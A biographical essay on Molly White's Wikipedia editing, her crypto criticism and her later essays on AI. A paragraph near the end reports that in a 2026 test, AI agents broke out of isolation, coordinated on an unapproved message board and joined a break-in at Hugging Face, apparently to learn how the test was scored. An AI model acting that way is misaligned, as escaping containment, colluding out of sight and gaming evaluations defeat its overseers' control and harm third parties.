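# Molly White: Wikipedia editor, software engineer and critic of the crypto and AI industries

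## Wikipedia and software engineering, 2006 to 2022

Molly White (born 1993) is an American software engineer and writer who has edited Wikipedia since her early teens and became widely known in 2022 as a critic of the cryptocurrency industry. According to her home page, she publishes a reader-funded newsletter, Citation Needed, and runs websites that record the crypto industry's failures and track its spending on US elections. People who follow AI read her because she examines that industry in the same way, comparing what companies promise with what their products do. In an interview with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, she declined to call AI good or bad. She objected to large companies profiting from work that people had put online without expecting that use, and to marketing she called "incredibly misleading".

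A blockchain is a digital ledger that many computers keep, designed so that nobody can alter past entries. Cryptocurrency, or crypto, means digital tokens that exist as entries on a blockchain and that people trade for money. Web3 is a proposed version of the web, built on blockchains, that investors promoted heavily from 2021. Generative AI is software that produces text, images or code after training on large amounts of existing material. A large language model (LLM) is a generative AI model for text and code, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

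### GorillaWarfare

White first changed a website on Neopets, a children's game whose players could rewrite the code of their own user pages. She told EFF that she was "like 12" when she read that anyone could edit Wikipedia and took "anyone" to include her. In Northeastern University's *'Gem of Northeastern,' Molly White takes on crypto*, she says she was 13. Either age is possible, since White (2018) dates her start to 2006 in *Arbitration Committee Elections December 2018/Candidates/GorillaWarfare/Statement*. She lost the password to her first account after a year and has edited mainly as GorillaWarfare since. She says she only became active around 2010, and she became an administrator in August 2010, while still in high school.

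An administrator is a volunteer whom other editors give extra powers, such as blocking users, deleting pages and restricting who may edit an article. Women's Media Center's *Wikipedia takes on harassment of contributors*, citing Reuters, reports about 3,500 administrators among 230,000 volunteer editors. Administrators have no special authority over what an article says. No editorial board vets changes before they appear, and an administrator who disagrees with a sentence has to argue about it on the article's discussion page ("talk page"), as any other editor would.

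White then served on the Arbitration Committee, the elected panel that makes binding decisions on disputes between English Wikipedia's editors. She was a member from January 2014 to December 2017, took a year off because she needed a break, and stood again in December 2018. In April 2020 she put her service at "over five years", and in late January 2021 The Signpost's *In the media* (2021), a column in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, described her as a former member. That fits a third two-year term in 2019 and 2020, which would make six years in all. She also gained two sensitive permissions: "oversight", which lets her hide private information in a page's history, and "checkuser", which gives access to technical data for working out whether one person is behind several accounts.

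Arbitrators' work confuses outsiders, as it did many in January 2015, when the committee ruled on Gamergate, a campaign of online attacks on women in video games and on journalists. The fight had spread to the Wikipedia article about it. In *FAQ*, a post for the friends, strangers and reporters who kept asking, White (2015) described a panel of fifteen unpaid volunteers. Editors elect arbitrators every year, mostly for staggered two-year terms. Arbitrators rule only on conduct, never on content. They hear appeals from banned users, remove the powers of administrators who misuse them, and judge disputes that every other procedure has failed to settle, which then came to between eleven and sixteen cases a year.

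The Gamergate case shows how slow and formal arbitration on Wikipedia is. An editor asked for a hearing on November 10, 2014. Seven arbitrators voted to accept the case, three voted against, and White recused herself from that vote. Editors then had about a month to submit evidence, either publicly as links to particular edits or privately by email, while three arbitrators drafted a decision. The committee posted the draft publicly on January 19, rewrote much of it, and closed the case ten days later. It barred eleven users from editing about Gamergate or any gender-related dispute and banned one from the site. The sanctions affected about 150 people, most of them through existing penalties and warnings that the committee brought under its own system.

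Critics said that the committee had banned only feminists. White denied this, saying the users it punished held varied opinions. Others asked why White, an outspoken feminist and at the time the only woman on the committee, had rejoined the case after first recusing herself. She answered that holding an opinion isn't a conflict of interest, and that by the critics' logic an American could not hear a case about American politics. Her answer is reasonable, but it leaves the decision to the arbitrator whose impartiality people doubt, as she partly conceded by calling recusal "a judgment call". When she ran in 2018, she named her reputation as a feminist, gave the shortage of women candidates as one reason for standing, and told anyone who thought her views unsuitable for an arbitrator to vote against her. She also criticised her early service, saying she had been too timid to speak up when she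 thought something was wrong.

### Writing about what she dislikes

White's first Wikipedia articles were about emo bands. She then wrote about women scientists, and has said she is proud of her article on Mary Jackson, a NASA mathematician. After the 2016 presidential election, she began writing about the far right. Washington Monthly (2021) credits her with writing much of the articles on Gab and Parler, two social networks popular among Trump supporters, and a significant share of the one on the Boogaloo movement, an American militia movement. *First she documented the alt-right. Now she's coming for crypto*, Gerrit De Vynck's profile for The Washington Post (2022), also credits her with work on the Gamergate articles and puts her total at more than 100,000 edits over 15 years, or about 18 a day. An edit can be a new article or the removal of a swear word, so the total is a better measure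 of how persistently she edited than of how much she wrote.

Andrew Lih, a Wikipedia administrator and author who has known White since she was a teenager, finds her choice of subjects unusual. In The Boston Globe's *Meet Molly White, the Mass. software engineer going after the crypto industry* (2022), he said that most editors write about what interests them personally, whereas White takes on things "she absolutely doesn't like".

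Wikipedia's neutrality rule requires articles to represent "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias" the significant views that reliable sources have published. Editors don't have to find a midpoint between those views. A second rule, verifiability, keeps out anything that no reputable source supports, even if the editor knows it to be true. The sources themselves may have a slant. Editors keep a chart of publications with the current consensus on how far to trust each one, which changes over time. They stopped accepting the Daily Mail as a reference for facts in 2017 and Breitbart in 2018.

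In *Wikipedia FAQ*, White explains how she applies this when someone writes to her that an article is biased. She asks what they mean. She wants to know if the article leaves out an important view published in reliable sources, or misreports the sources it cites. But if the article just doesn't reflect the person's own view, and no reliable source supports that view, the article won't change. When people say a feminist shouldn't write about the manosphere (online communities hostile to feminism), she replies that Wikipedia forbids advocacy but doesn't require editors to have no opinions.

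Her article on Epik was a hard test of the rule. Epik is a domain registrar that had taken on far-right organisations after other registrars dropped them. White (2020) gives her side of the dispute in *Response to the Change.org petition about me*. Epik's chief executive, Rob Monster, considered the article unfair. White replied that it was critical because reliable coverage of the company was largely critical, and that neither he nor his supporters had told her which statements were false. That is a sufficient answer under Wikipedia's rules, but Monster's complaint does reflect a real limitation of them. A neutral article is roughly as critical as the press has been, and Wikipedia's editors decide among themselves which outlets count. Readers who distrust those outlets will find the article slanted however carefully its author followed the rules.

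The dispute also brought a petition accusing her of extortion, which Change.org later took down, and a forum comment about turning up at her home. Such harassment came with the work, and because of it she answers complaints about articles on Wikipedia's public talk pages and won't argue about them on Twitter. It also taught her why abuse is hard to police in practice. In the Gamergate case, some editors wanted the committee to punish harassment that had happened on other sites. White explained that arbitrators would then have had to link an outside account to a Wikipedia editor, which could expose someone who wrote under a pseudonym. An impostor could also misbehave in an editor's name to get that editor punished. The heaviest penalty available was a ban from Wikipedia. This experience prepared her to question web3 companies when they later proposed putting social networks on ledgers from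 which nobody can delete anything.

### January 6, 2021

Wikipedia's article on the attack on the US Capitol is the best-documented example of White and her fellow editors at work. Jason Moore, a digital strategist in Portland, Oregon, who edits as Another Believer, was watching cable news that day. At 1:34 p.m. Washington time he created a short page titled "January 2021 Donald Trump rally", because the event was still only a rally. White was the second person to edit it, according to The Signpost.

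Rioters breached the building shortly after 2 p.m., and an editor added the news to the article at 2:33. In the Social Science Research Council's *2021 Storming the US Capital*, an editor estimated that someone saved a change every ten seconds at the peak. Many more attempts failed because two people tried to save conflicting versions at once. By January 10, almost 800 people had made more than 4,500 edits, and the article had nearly 14,000 words and over 480 sources. About a month after the attack, Washington Monthly counted more than 1,000 editors and nearly 13,000 words, so editors had evidently cut a good deal of text.

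The editors' job was to read news reports, decide which to trust, and put together what those supported, so none of them needed to have been in Washington. One user proposed adding that the rioters were really antifa (left-wing anti-fascist activists) and offered four sources, but the claim was never added. An editor with the username Anachronist went through the sources. The student newspaper was not reliable, and the Washington Times article contradicted the claim it was cited to support. Editors did not accept Fox News for political reporting, and the last source was a self-published blog.

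The title was harder to settle because reliable sources disagreed. Wikipedia's sourcing rules can quickly rule out a false claim, but they are much less help in choosing between words that reputable outlets all use. Editors argued for protest, riot, siege, breach, insurrection and coup. On the morning of January 7 one of them changed the title to "2021 storming of the United States Capitol", but the argument continued. Volunteers listed the words that outlets had used, including "coup" in The Atlantic and the Los Angeles Times and "insurrection" in the Associated Press and NPR. A proposal to switch to "riot" failed on February 4, partly because several editors preferred to wait and see which term sources would settle on, according to the closing note in Wikipedia's *Talk:January 6 United States Capitol attack/Archive 14* (2021). The article's title is now "January 6 United States Capitol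 attack".

From the evening of January 6, and for the next two days, administrators allowed only accounts that were at least 30 days old and had made more than 500 edits to change the page directly. White told Washington Monthly that this "helped enormously with the level of disruption". She worked for about twelve hours on the article and related pages in roughly the first week, according to an excerpt from The Washington Post in the Social Science Research Council's *Wikipedia turns 20*.

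She didn't claim that the result was typical. She told the Post that having many editors helps to bring in different viewpoints, and that "it is the lower-profile pages that are more susceptible" to disinformation. The same rules protect most pages less well than the Capitol page because they have only a few people checking them, not a thousand. The Scots-language Wikipedia is an extreme case. In 2020 a Reddit user discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had written almost half of its articles.

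White said she had spent that day editing because she was "horrified and anxious" and editing was better than scrolling through bad news. When she wants to understand something, she edits the Wikipedia article about it as she learns. She tried this with web3 in late 2021, found that hardly anyone could say what the word meant, and concluded that her opinion of web3 was too strong for an encyclopedia.

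### Software, and leaving HubSpot

White did all of this unpaid and earned her living from software. She entered Northeastern University in Boston in 2011 thinking she might become an electrical engineer, but changed course after discovering how much she liked writing code, according to *Molly White*, a profile by Khoury College, the university's computer science school. She joined a student hacking club there and helped to organise a hackathon. She also did two of Northeastern's student work placements, called co-ops, at HubSpot, a marketing and sales software company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The first ran from July to December 2014, so she was working there when the Gamergate case opened.

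According to her CV, White graduated in 2016 with a bachelor's degree in computer science and joined HubSpot full-time that May. She became a senior engineer in July 2017 and a tech lead four months later. For the next four and a half years she led several teams on the company's developer platform and internal tooling, while also writing code and mentoring other engineers. Outside work, she has contributed to MediaWiki, the software that runs Wikipedia, and wrote the timeline generator behind her crypto website, according to the podcast Reimagining the Internet, which interviewed her.

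Both halves of this background went into her case against web3, whose promoters liked to hold up Wikipedia as the kind of community project that blockchains would multiply. In February 2022 the technology journalist Casey Newton, in *Why you can't rebuild Wikipedia with crypto*, asked her about it. White said that community projects keep running into the same troubles: decisions on which members split, abuse among members, and outsiders with a stake in the result. Money makes each of them worse. Wikipedia's editors mostly want to improve a reference work, and she thought it a very good thing that the site doesn't pay them. (Anyone may reuse what they write, AI companies included.)

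She compared Wikipedia with Everipedia, a rival encyclopedia that rewards editors with crypto tokens. On the day she looked, two people had made six edits on Everipedia in an hour, while English Wikipedia was receiving 160 a minute. The tokens can't explain the whole gap, since Wikipedia had started more than a decade earlier and had more readers. That spring, after White proposed the change and editors voted on it, the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that hosts Wikipedia, stopped accepting cryptocurrency donations.

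White left HubSpot in May 2022. She told The Boston Globe that she was recovering from burnout and that the crypto website, which she ran for fun, had played no part in the decision. She expected to return to full-time engineering soon. Her CV lists a one-year fellowship at Harvard's Library Innovation Lab, starting that November, and her independent research and writing, but no engineering job since.

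## Web3 Is Going Just Great and the Citation Needed newsletter

Accounts differ on whether White created Wikipedia's article on web3 in late 2021 or worked on an existing one. De Vynck reports that she "started to write a Wikipedia article on it", which could mean either. CryptoGlobe (2022) quotes her Wikipedia biography, which then credited her with starting the page, but the passage follows De Vynck's profile so closely that it probably isn't independent evidence. According to other accounts, she examined an existing article. Either way, she found many scams in her reading, as well as a shortage of definitions.

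White had known about crypto for years but hadn't cared much about it. In the Reimagining the Internet episode *Molly White Thinks Web3 is Going Just Great*, she told the host, Ethan Zuckerman, that she used to picture software engineers losing a couple of hundred dollars on it. By 2021, promoters were selling tokens to people who didn't know what a blockchain was. Zuckerman, who had written about crypto scams in Kenya years earlier, found it interesting that nobody had compiled a record of the failures sooner. News coverage also annoyed White. A WIRED profile quoted by OSNews says she thought journalists paid too much attention to people getting rich and too little to the thefts. She couldn't include her opinions on Wikipedia because of its neutrality rule, so she spent a few weeks coding her own site, meant to "entertain me and me alone", and launched it on December 14, 2021.

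### How the site works

Web3 Is Going Just Great is a timeline of things going wrong, listed newest first and going back to the start of 2021. White searches news and crypto sites for incidents and writes a paragraph or two on each, with a date, a headline and links to her sources. Many are "rug pulls", in which a project's creators disappear with buyers' money. The prose is dry, and most of the comedy comes from the facts, though she adds tags such as "#badidea" and "#yikes". She told Newton that after a decade of writing Wikipedia articles she defaults to a detached encyclopedic style, and that her opinions show in which incidents she picks.

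She chose to keep the entries short. She told Newton that a long essay on crypto has to define half a dozen terms before it can make a point, and many readers give up. Anyone can enjoy an entry or two without that preparation. The site had more than 225,000 visitors in its first two months. By the end of 2022 it had just over a thousand entries, 855 of them from that year.

On the site's About page, White tells readers that it reflects her own opinions and sends anyone who wants a neutral account to Wikipedia. She also discloses that she owns no NFTs and no substantial amount of cryptocurrency, and that she isn't betting on prices to fall. (An NFT, or non-fungible token, is a blockchain entry that marks someone as the owner of a picture or other item.)

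Her best-known early piece of research was a long Twitter thread about Cryptoland, a plan to buy a Fijian island for crypto enthusiasts. Its founders announced it in November 2021 with a sale of 10,000 NFTs, 60 of them tied to plots of land, according to Know Your Meme. White watched the promotional cartoon and then read the organising documents, which most people sharing the video had not done. De Vynck says she found a business plan full of contradictions and an address in the Seychelles, a tax haven that earlier crypto scams had used. She posted the thread on January 4, 2022, and within two days it had reached the technology press, including The Next Web's *Welcome to Cryptoland* (2022). The $12 million contract for the island later fell through, as Schultz reports in *UPDATED*, citing The Guardian, and by May the project's website appeared inactive. It is impossible to say whether ridicule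 ended Cryptoland or the founders would have failed to raise the money anyway.

White gained the most credit when FTX, one of the world's largest crypto exchanges, collapsed in November 2022. US prosecutors soon charged its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with fraud. The Boston Globe (2023) notes that White had chronicled some of the company's questionable business moves months before it went bankrupt. That was an achievement, though recording odd deals is easier than predicting a fraud. She has never claimed to have predicted it, and she often says she doesn't try to predict what will happen in crypto.

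### The Grift Counter

White's Grift Counter, a number with flames around it in the corner of the page, adds up the losses as the reader scrolls. It was nearing $10 billion in mid-May 2022 and passed $12 billion in May 2023. That September, Khalili (2023) gave a figure of $67 billion in *FRAUD TRACKER*. Most of that figure comes from a change of method rather than new thefts. In July, White had added some of the largest company collapses, which she had previously left out because she couldn't express how uncertain the sums were. The total before that change was around $12.66 billion, according to the FAQ on Web3 is Going Just Great.

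White converts lost tokens into dollars at their price on the day of the event. The choice of day matters a great deal, since the almost 120,000 bitcoin that hackers took from the exchange Bitfinex in 2016 were worth $72 million at the time and several billion dollars by early 2022. For a stolen NFT, she usually takes the price at which the thief resold it. Earlier sale prices are unreliable because owners can trade with themselves. Someone whose NFT is worth $100,000 can "sell" it for $150,000 to a second account they control, and the public record then appears to show a buyer at that price. When a token hardly trades, multiplying its price by the number of tokens gives a sum that nobody could have cashed out, and White labels such figures "notional".

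The counter totals the approximate dollar value of what people lost in the incidents White chose to write up. It doesn't measure how much ordinary money they had put in, which she says is usually impossible to work out. It also excludes everyday losses from falling prices, which were far larger. The value of all cryptocurrencies fell from nearly $3 trillion in November 2021 to around $1.3 trillion the following May. The counter can't be used to calculate a failure rate either, because the site leaves out projects that work.

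A few large thefts account for much of the total. *In 2022, web3 went just great* puts that year's hacks and scams at $4.27 billion, which White calls very conservative. About $1.8 billion of that came from five attacks on "bridges", services that move tokens from one blockchain to another. The largest took $625 million from the bridge behind Axie Infinity, a video game that many people in the Philippines played for income. White attributes that theft to Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. A dollar of a rich collector's NFT adds as much to the counter as a dollar of a player's earnings, although it was losses like the player's that made White angry enough to keep going.

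### Her case against web3

White presented her main arguments to a full room on the crypto stage at Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, days before FTX failed. *Is web3 bullshit?* (2022), her transcript of the talk, begins with goals she shares with web3's builders, including a web that a few giant companies don't control. She then argues that blockchains are a bad way to achieve those goals.

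Her first objection is that web3 founders start with the blockchain and look for something to do with it, whereas engineers normally start with a problem and then choose a way to store the data. She told Newton that nobody goes around asking what they could solve with a linked list, a basic way of storing items in order. When she pressed executives on what their products did, they talked about potential. At Web Summit she replied that she could make the same promises about steam-powered computing.

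One of her favourite examples is Spice DAO. A DAO, or decentralised autonomous organisation, is a group that pools money and makes decisions by voting with tokens. This one paid $3 million for a storyboard book from an unmade film of *Dune*, believing it could produce its own animated version. Under copyright law, buying a book doesn't give the buyer the right to adapt it, even if the buyer is a DAO.

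Of White's arguments, the one about abuse owes most to her years on Wikipedia. Promoters of blockchain social networks advertised that no moderator could remove a post. White pointed out that if someone stores something "truly horrific" on a blockchain, it also stays there forever. Defenders answered that the websites people use to read the blockchain could hide such material. White told Zuckerman that they "can't have it both ways," because a few large sites would then decide what everyone sees, which is the arrangement web3 was supposed to end.

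Payments raise a similar problem. A crypto wallet is identified by a string of characters rather than a name, but its transactions are permanently public. Exchanges that turn tokens into ordinary money often have to check customers' identities, and software can infer which wallets have the same owner. Anyone who connects a wallet to a person can see every transaction that person has made with it. White developed this into a guest lecture at Stanford in March 2022, "Abuse on the blockchain", which drew more than 20,000 views on YouTube. She thought companies had neglected the problem because few of the people building or criticizing web3 were among those who suffer most from harassment.

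Her third argument is about power. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, published slides that promoted web3 as a cure for the "Big Tech oligopoly". White noted that the firm had invested in Facebook and Instagram, and had led several funding rounds for OpenSea, an NFT marketplace that it presented as part of the cure but that already dominated its own market. She was less careful about Bitcoin. On the podcast she said that a tiny number of wallets held the "vast majority" of it, though she added that she would have to check the exact share of wallets. Zuckerman then read out a figure from her own blog that showed 0.01% of wallets holding 27% of Bitcoin, which is extreme concentration but not a majority.

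White does credit web3 with drawing attention to open-source software and community projects, and with bringing artists and other newcomers into technology. In May 2022 she also accepted that crypto can help people whose existing options are so bad that almost any alternative is better, such as someone sending money to a relative in a country under sanctions. She expected anything good to emerge "despite the technologies rather than as a result of them".

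According to De Vynck, the people White criticises say she cherry-picks dramatic failures to misrepresent an industry of mostly good people and good ideas. They are right that a list of disasters can't show how common disasters are, but her objections to permanent records and concentrated ownership don't depend on the list.

A better defence of blockchains is that some people need a ledger nobody can alter. Opposition groups under authoritarian governments have welcomed them as a way around hostile banks and officials. A moderator can't delete an abusive post from a blockchain, but for the same reason a censor can't delete a dissident's. White has no complete answer to this defence and has conceded part of it in discussing sanctions. She does have a partial answer, because a public record of every payment is dangerous for a dissident whose government can work out who owns the wallet. Even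 where the defence succeeds, it doesn't cover her main target, the Super Bowl advertisements telling everyone to buy tokens, because it only justifies a specialised tool for people in unusual danger.

### The Wikimedia vote and advice to lawmakers

The Wikimedia Foundation had accepted crypto since 2014. In *Should the Wikimedia Foundation continue to accept cryptocurrency donations?* (2022), an essay for other editors, White recalled that the technology had seemed at the time to share the free-software movement's ideals of privacy and decentralisation. On January 10, 2022, she opened a public discussion proposing that the foundation stop accepting it. According to The Defiant's *Wikipedia Community Pushes Back Against Crypto Donations*, she argued that cryptocurrencies were extremely risky investments and that accepting them signalled endorsement. She also argued that those that run on "proof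 of work", in which computers compete to add entries by doing huge numbers of calculations, clashed with the foundation's environmental commitments. Stopping would cost little, because only 347 people had donated crypto the year before, giving about $131,000, or 0.08% of revenue.

The discussion lasted three months. Excluding new accounts and unregistered users, 232 people (71%) supported the proposal and 94 (29%) opposed it. Opponents argued that some cryptocurrencies use far less energy, that ordinary money has environmental costs too, and that crypto gives people in oppressive countries a safer way to donate.

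Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, reviewed its own policy that winter and decided to refuse proof-of-work coins but keep accepting others. The environmental argument supports only a policy like Mozilla's. A complete ban would need White's other claim, that taking the money endorses the industry. Zuckerman asked her why Wikipedia shouldn't take some of that wealth and use it for good. She replied by describing how concentrated Bitcoin ownership was, which doesn't answer his question.

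White covered the result on her own site on April 12, in *The Wikimedia community formally requests that the Wikimedia Foundation no longer accept cryptocurrency donations* (2022). The entry is a good test of her method because its main source is the closing summary by an editor called Vermont. Her facts hold up, as the count matches the independent report in Input and she notes that crypto had been a small source of income. But she quotes the summary's arguments in favour, then skips to the tally with an ellipsis. The entry mentions "a significant minority in opposition" but leaves out the opponents' reasons. It also doesn't mention that White made the proposal. On Wikipedia, another editor would probably have fixed both omissions, but a personal site has no other editors.

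The vote was only a request, but the foundation agreed to it. Citing feedback from volunteers and donors, it announced on May 1 that it would close its account with BitPay, which processed the donations (Fortune, 2022).

Her effect on government is harder to trace. In June 2022, White and 25 other technologists urged Congress in a letter to regulate crypto and resist the industry's lobbying. They called blockchains "poorly suited for just about every purpose" that promoters presented as a public benefit. She also opposed a bill by Senators Kirsten Gillibrand and Cynthia Lummis as too lenient. She argued that the Securities and Exchange Commission, not the commodities regulator, should oversee tokens because people buy them as investments. De Vynck reports that she advised Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Rhode Island Democrat, on possible crypto legislation, but does not name any bill that resulted.

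That July she gave a statement to the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a panel of US regulators, and in December she submitted written testimony to the German parliament. Officials wanted to hear from her, but the Wikimedia decision was the only one that year that clearly resulted from something she did.

### Harvard and the newsletter

After leaving HubSpot, White planned to spend one to three months walking her dog and reading novels. By August she was working at least twenty hours a week on crypto research, unpaid. In *Issue 0*, White wrote that she had so far accepted only $477, in donations towards the website's hosting costs. She wanted to keep going with less worry about having no income, and she noted that a job tends to be the best way to get health insurance in the United States. So she started a newsletter, first on Patreon and then on Substack, which both let readers pay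 writers directly. She called it Whitespace and later renamed it Citation Needed, after the tag that Wikipedia editors attach to unsupported claims.

White then took up two posts at Harvard. Cushman (2022) announced her fellowship at the university's Library Innovation Lab on November 15, 2022. She had already accepted an invitation to become an affiliate of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society, and Berkman Klein Center's *Molly White Tracks Crypto Scams. It's Going Just Great* (2023) lists her as one. Her brief at the lab was more sympathetic to web3 than her website might suggest. She was to examine the aims she shared with its supporters, such as community-run projects and wider access to financial services, and to consider what attracted people to the movement.

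According to her CV, the fellowship ran from November 2022 to October 2023. In January 2023 she held a public conversation with the law professor Jonathan Zittrain, and in March and April she worked on a seminar series about blockchain "solutions" to social and political problems. In March she also spoke at the South by Southwest festival, where she briefly discussed AI.

The newsletter combined a digest of the week's crypto disasters with longer analysis, and every special edition in its first months was about the collapse of FTX. White now describes its scope as cryptocurrency, technology and technology policy. She doesn't use AI tools to write it, and readers are its only source of income. All articles are free, with a suggested payment of $10 a month or $100 a year for readers who want to support it. Paying members can comment, and in the early days they also got each issue slightly sooner.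 White refuses sponsored posts, and Web3 Is Going Just Great carries no advertising. This protects her from the conflict of interest she sees in crypto publications with ties to the industry, but it leaves her dependent on readers who mostly agree with her already and are unlikely to pay for writing that challenges their views.

White left Substack in early January 2024, after the company declined to remove Nazi newsletters as other writers on the platform had asked in an open letter. In *Citation Needed has a new home*, she called the company's explanation disingenuous and insulting. Substack then banned five such newsletters, a response she called "completely inadequate" in *Migrating from Substack to self-hosted Ghost*. She moved to Ghost, an open-source publishing program that she runs herself. This ordinary software gives her the independence from platform owners' terms that Web3's promoters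 had promised writers.

The website has also had imitators. Amy Castor and David Gerard, fellow crypto critics, started Pivot to AI, which they pitched as White's timeline with AI in place of web3. *Crypto is going* quotes her relieved response: "maybe now people will stop asking me to do it lol".

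## Her essays on AI, 2023 to 2025

White came to AI through her work on crypto. On March 14, 2023, she appeared at South by Southwest in what SXSW's *Popping the Web3 Bubble* describes as a conversation with De Vynck about web3 and the duties of technologists. In an interview four days earlier, she told Cheredar (2023), in *Where Have All the Crypto Bros Gone?*, that promoters had described web3 as a magical invention, but a closer look showed a slow database. She said the same thing was happening with AI, where many of the new tools turned out to be "just a large language model". She wanted journalists to learn how a technology works before repeating claims by people with money in it.

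In *Issue 22*, White (2023) wrote that AI and the metaverse had replaced crypto as "the shiniest object in the room" at the festival. A McLaren covered in pictures of the Dogecoin dog drove past her, and its owner had become an "AI consultant".

The comparison works well for the promoters and the press but less well for the software. Calling a blockchain a slow database is a serious criticism because faster databases already exist and do the same job. Nothing else in 2023 did what a large language model did, so dismissing one with the word "just" proves very little.

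In her April 2024 essay *AI isn't useless. But is it worth it?*, White explained why she had been slow to write about AI in depth. After years of writing about crypto, which she considered nearly all hype, she found it too easy to assume that AI was the same. Ethical worries kept her from trying the tools at first. When she did try them, the results were poor, and she privately dismissed the technology. ChatGPT had come out in November 2022, while FTX was collapsing, and she had no time to learn how to get useful answers from it.

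### Effective altruism and effective accelerationism

White's first long essay touching on AI, *Effective obfuscation*, appeared in Citation Needed in November 2023 and is about two movements in the debate over it. Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Effective accelerationism (e/acc) holds that technology, and AI above all, should advance as fast as possible. Many people first heard of EA because Bankman-Fried belonged to it, and of e/acc when OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and then reinstated him. Some commentators described the fight at OpenAI as one between the two movements. White responds that the movements are much alike and that most people who care about AI belong to neither.

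White argues that effective altruism and effective accelerationism can each justify almost anything. Many effective altruists believe that a talented graduate does more good by taking a very well-paid job and donating the money than by working for a charity. White points out that this excuses working for a weapons maker, or hiring a cleaner to free up more hours for earning. Taken far enough, it could excuse a large fraud whose proceeds might someday go to good causes, which is how she interprets Bankman-Fried's conduct. On the accelerationist side, the investor Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz had just published a manifesto that, by White's account, treats people who want limits on AI as no better than murderers, because they might delay a life-saving invention.

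She also says that both movements assume enormously powerful AI is close. If AI may soon kill everyone or cure every disease, few people will spend time on badly paid data workers, biased algorithms or artists' rights, which is convenient for the companies responsible. She finds it suspicious that philosophies from Silicon Valley keep reaching conclusions that suit rich people. Her examples are the £15 million manor near Oxford that prominent effective altruists bought for conferences, and Andreessen's three houses in Malibu.

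White concedes that some effective altruists give away much of their income and live modestly. In a footnote, she adds that "AI safety" has many conflicting definitions and that most people who want AI developed responsibly aren't effective altruists.

The blogger Scott Alexander, who is sympathetic to EA, answered the movement's critics that same month in *In Continued Defense of Effective Altruism*, though he wasn't replying to White in particular. He credited EA with saving about 200,000 lives through its work on global health. That work weakens the claim that EA can justify anything, because a donor who pays for malaria nets can find out whether fewer children died, and can stop paying if they didn't. White's criticism is stronger when applied to estimates about people who may live a thousand years from now, because nobody can check them. It is stronger still against e/acc, because if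 the promised benefits have no limit, no harm measured today could be large enough to justify slowing down.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested one version of the distraction argument in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), using three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about AI as a threat to humanity made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias and misinformation. This is evidence against White's argument as it applies to the public, but it doesn't show whether such warnings distract legislators with limited time or funders with limited money.

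The argument from wealth is the weakest of the three, because a belief can be true even if people profit from it. White gives good reasons to check what these people say, but that requires evidence about AI, and the essay includes little. The two movements also want opposite things. Slower development would cost AI companies money, so the belief that AI is dangerous serves their interests less clearly than Andreessen's belief serves his. White responds that effective altruists push to build AI anyway.

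White also misleadingly describes artificial general intelligence, the technology both movements expect, as "a truly sentient, hyperintelligent artificial being". Most definitions don't require sentience, the ability to feel. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines the term as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The usual worry is about software that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal, whether or not it feels anything, but a reader who accepts White's definition will think the worry depends on sentience.

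In July 2026 that worry became less hypothetical. While OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by operating software themselves), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The incident was a long way from human extinction but was a real break-in, which makes it hard to place on either side of White's division between speculative dangers and harms happening now.

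### Trying the tools

By the spring of 2024, White had spent time using AI products. The essay she published that April describes what careful use of them was like at the time, and it is more favorable than many of her readers expected. She thought critics who called AI useless were hurting their own case, because people who had found it useful would stop listening to them.

White used ChatGPT to find words she couldn't quite recall, and it did this better than Google. When she had Anthropic's Claude proofread one of her newsletters, it listed eight problems. Four were her own mistakes, and a fifth was a mistake in a quotation. The other three were false alarms, including a suggestion that dates in 2024 should say 2023. She noted that ordinary proofreading software would have done much the same job without inventing errors.

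Coding went better. ChatGPT and GitHub's coding assistant, Copilot, were good at small, fiddly jobs for which she would otherwise have had to consult the documentation. They wrote routine tests and database queries, and at least once suggested a feature she hadn't known to look for. ChatGPT wrote a short program to convert her list of favourite blogs between file formats, and it ran correctly once she had put in the location of her file. But when she was building a browser extension, Copilot kept proposing code that looked plausible but didn't work, so she switched it off. She also asked Copilot to write a 3D open-world game, as someone does in a Microsoft Super Bowl advertisement. It replied that this was too complex for one response and offered a few lines of code for moving an object around.

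White thought the prose was the worst of what the models produced. She asked ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to write in various styles, including hers, and the results all sounded to her like the sugary voice she put on for customers when she waited tables. Later she asked GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, to help with a talk. It rewrote the draft badly, but its outline helped her see the structure she already had. In *Thoughts tagged "artificial intelligence"*, she concluded that LLMs are "terrible writers, but decent editorial rubber ducks". (Programmers sometimes find a bug by explaining it aloud to a rubber duck.) She also noticed that the models would never tell her to throw a draft away. Her rule against AI output in her newsletter covers images as well as text, with an exception for clearly marked examples.

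From these trials, White concluded that the technology was like an inexperienced and sometimes sloppy intern. It could help an experienced developer but not replace one. It was "not going to architect a project for you", and it would not come up with new ideas, because software built to produce likely text can only recombine what other people have thought.

This was a fair account of the tools of early 2024, but it soon failed as a forecast. White's essay had mentioned the programmer Simon Willison as someone who got real use out of LLMs. On his blog in February 2026, Willison (2026) quoted the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who thought coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since". In August he quoted another programmer, Paul Dix, on a million-line program that AI had written and then improved over a couple of months, and that was running on millions of developers'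 machines. The AI was translating existing software into another programming language, so it had something to check its work against. Dix thought people who dismissed the result for that reason were missing the point. Even the game in the advertisement looks less like fantasy, since Willison dates a turning point in making games with AI to October 2026.

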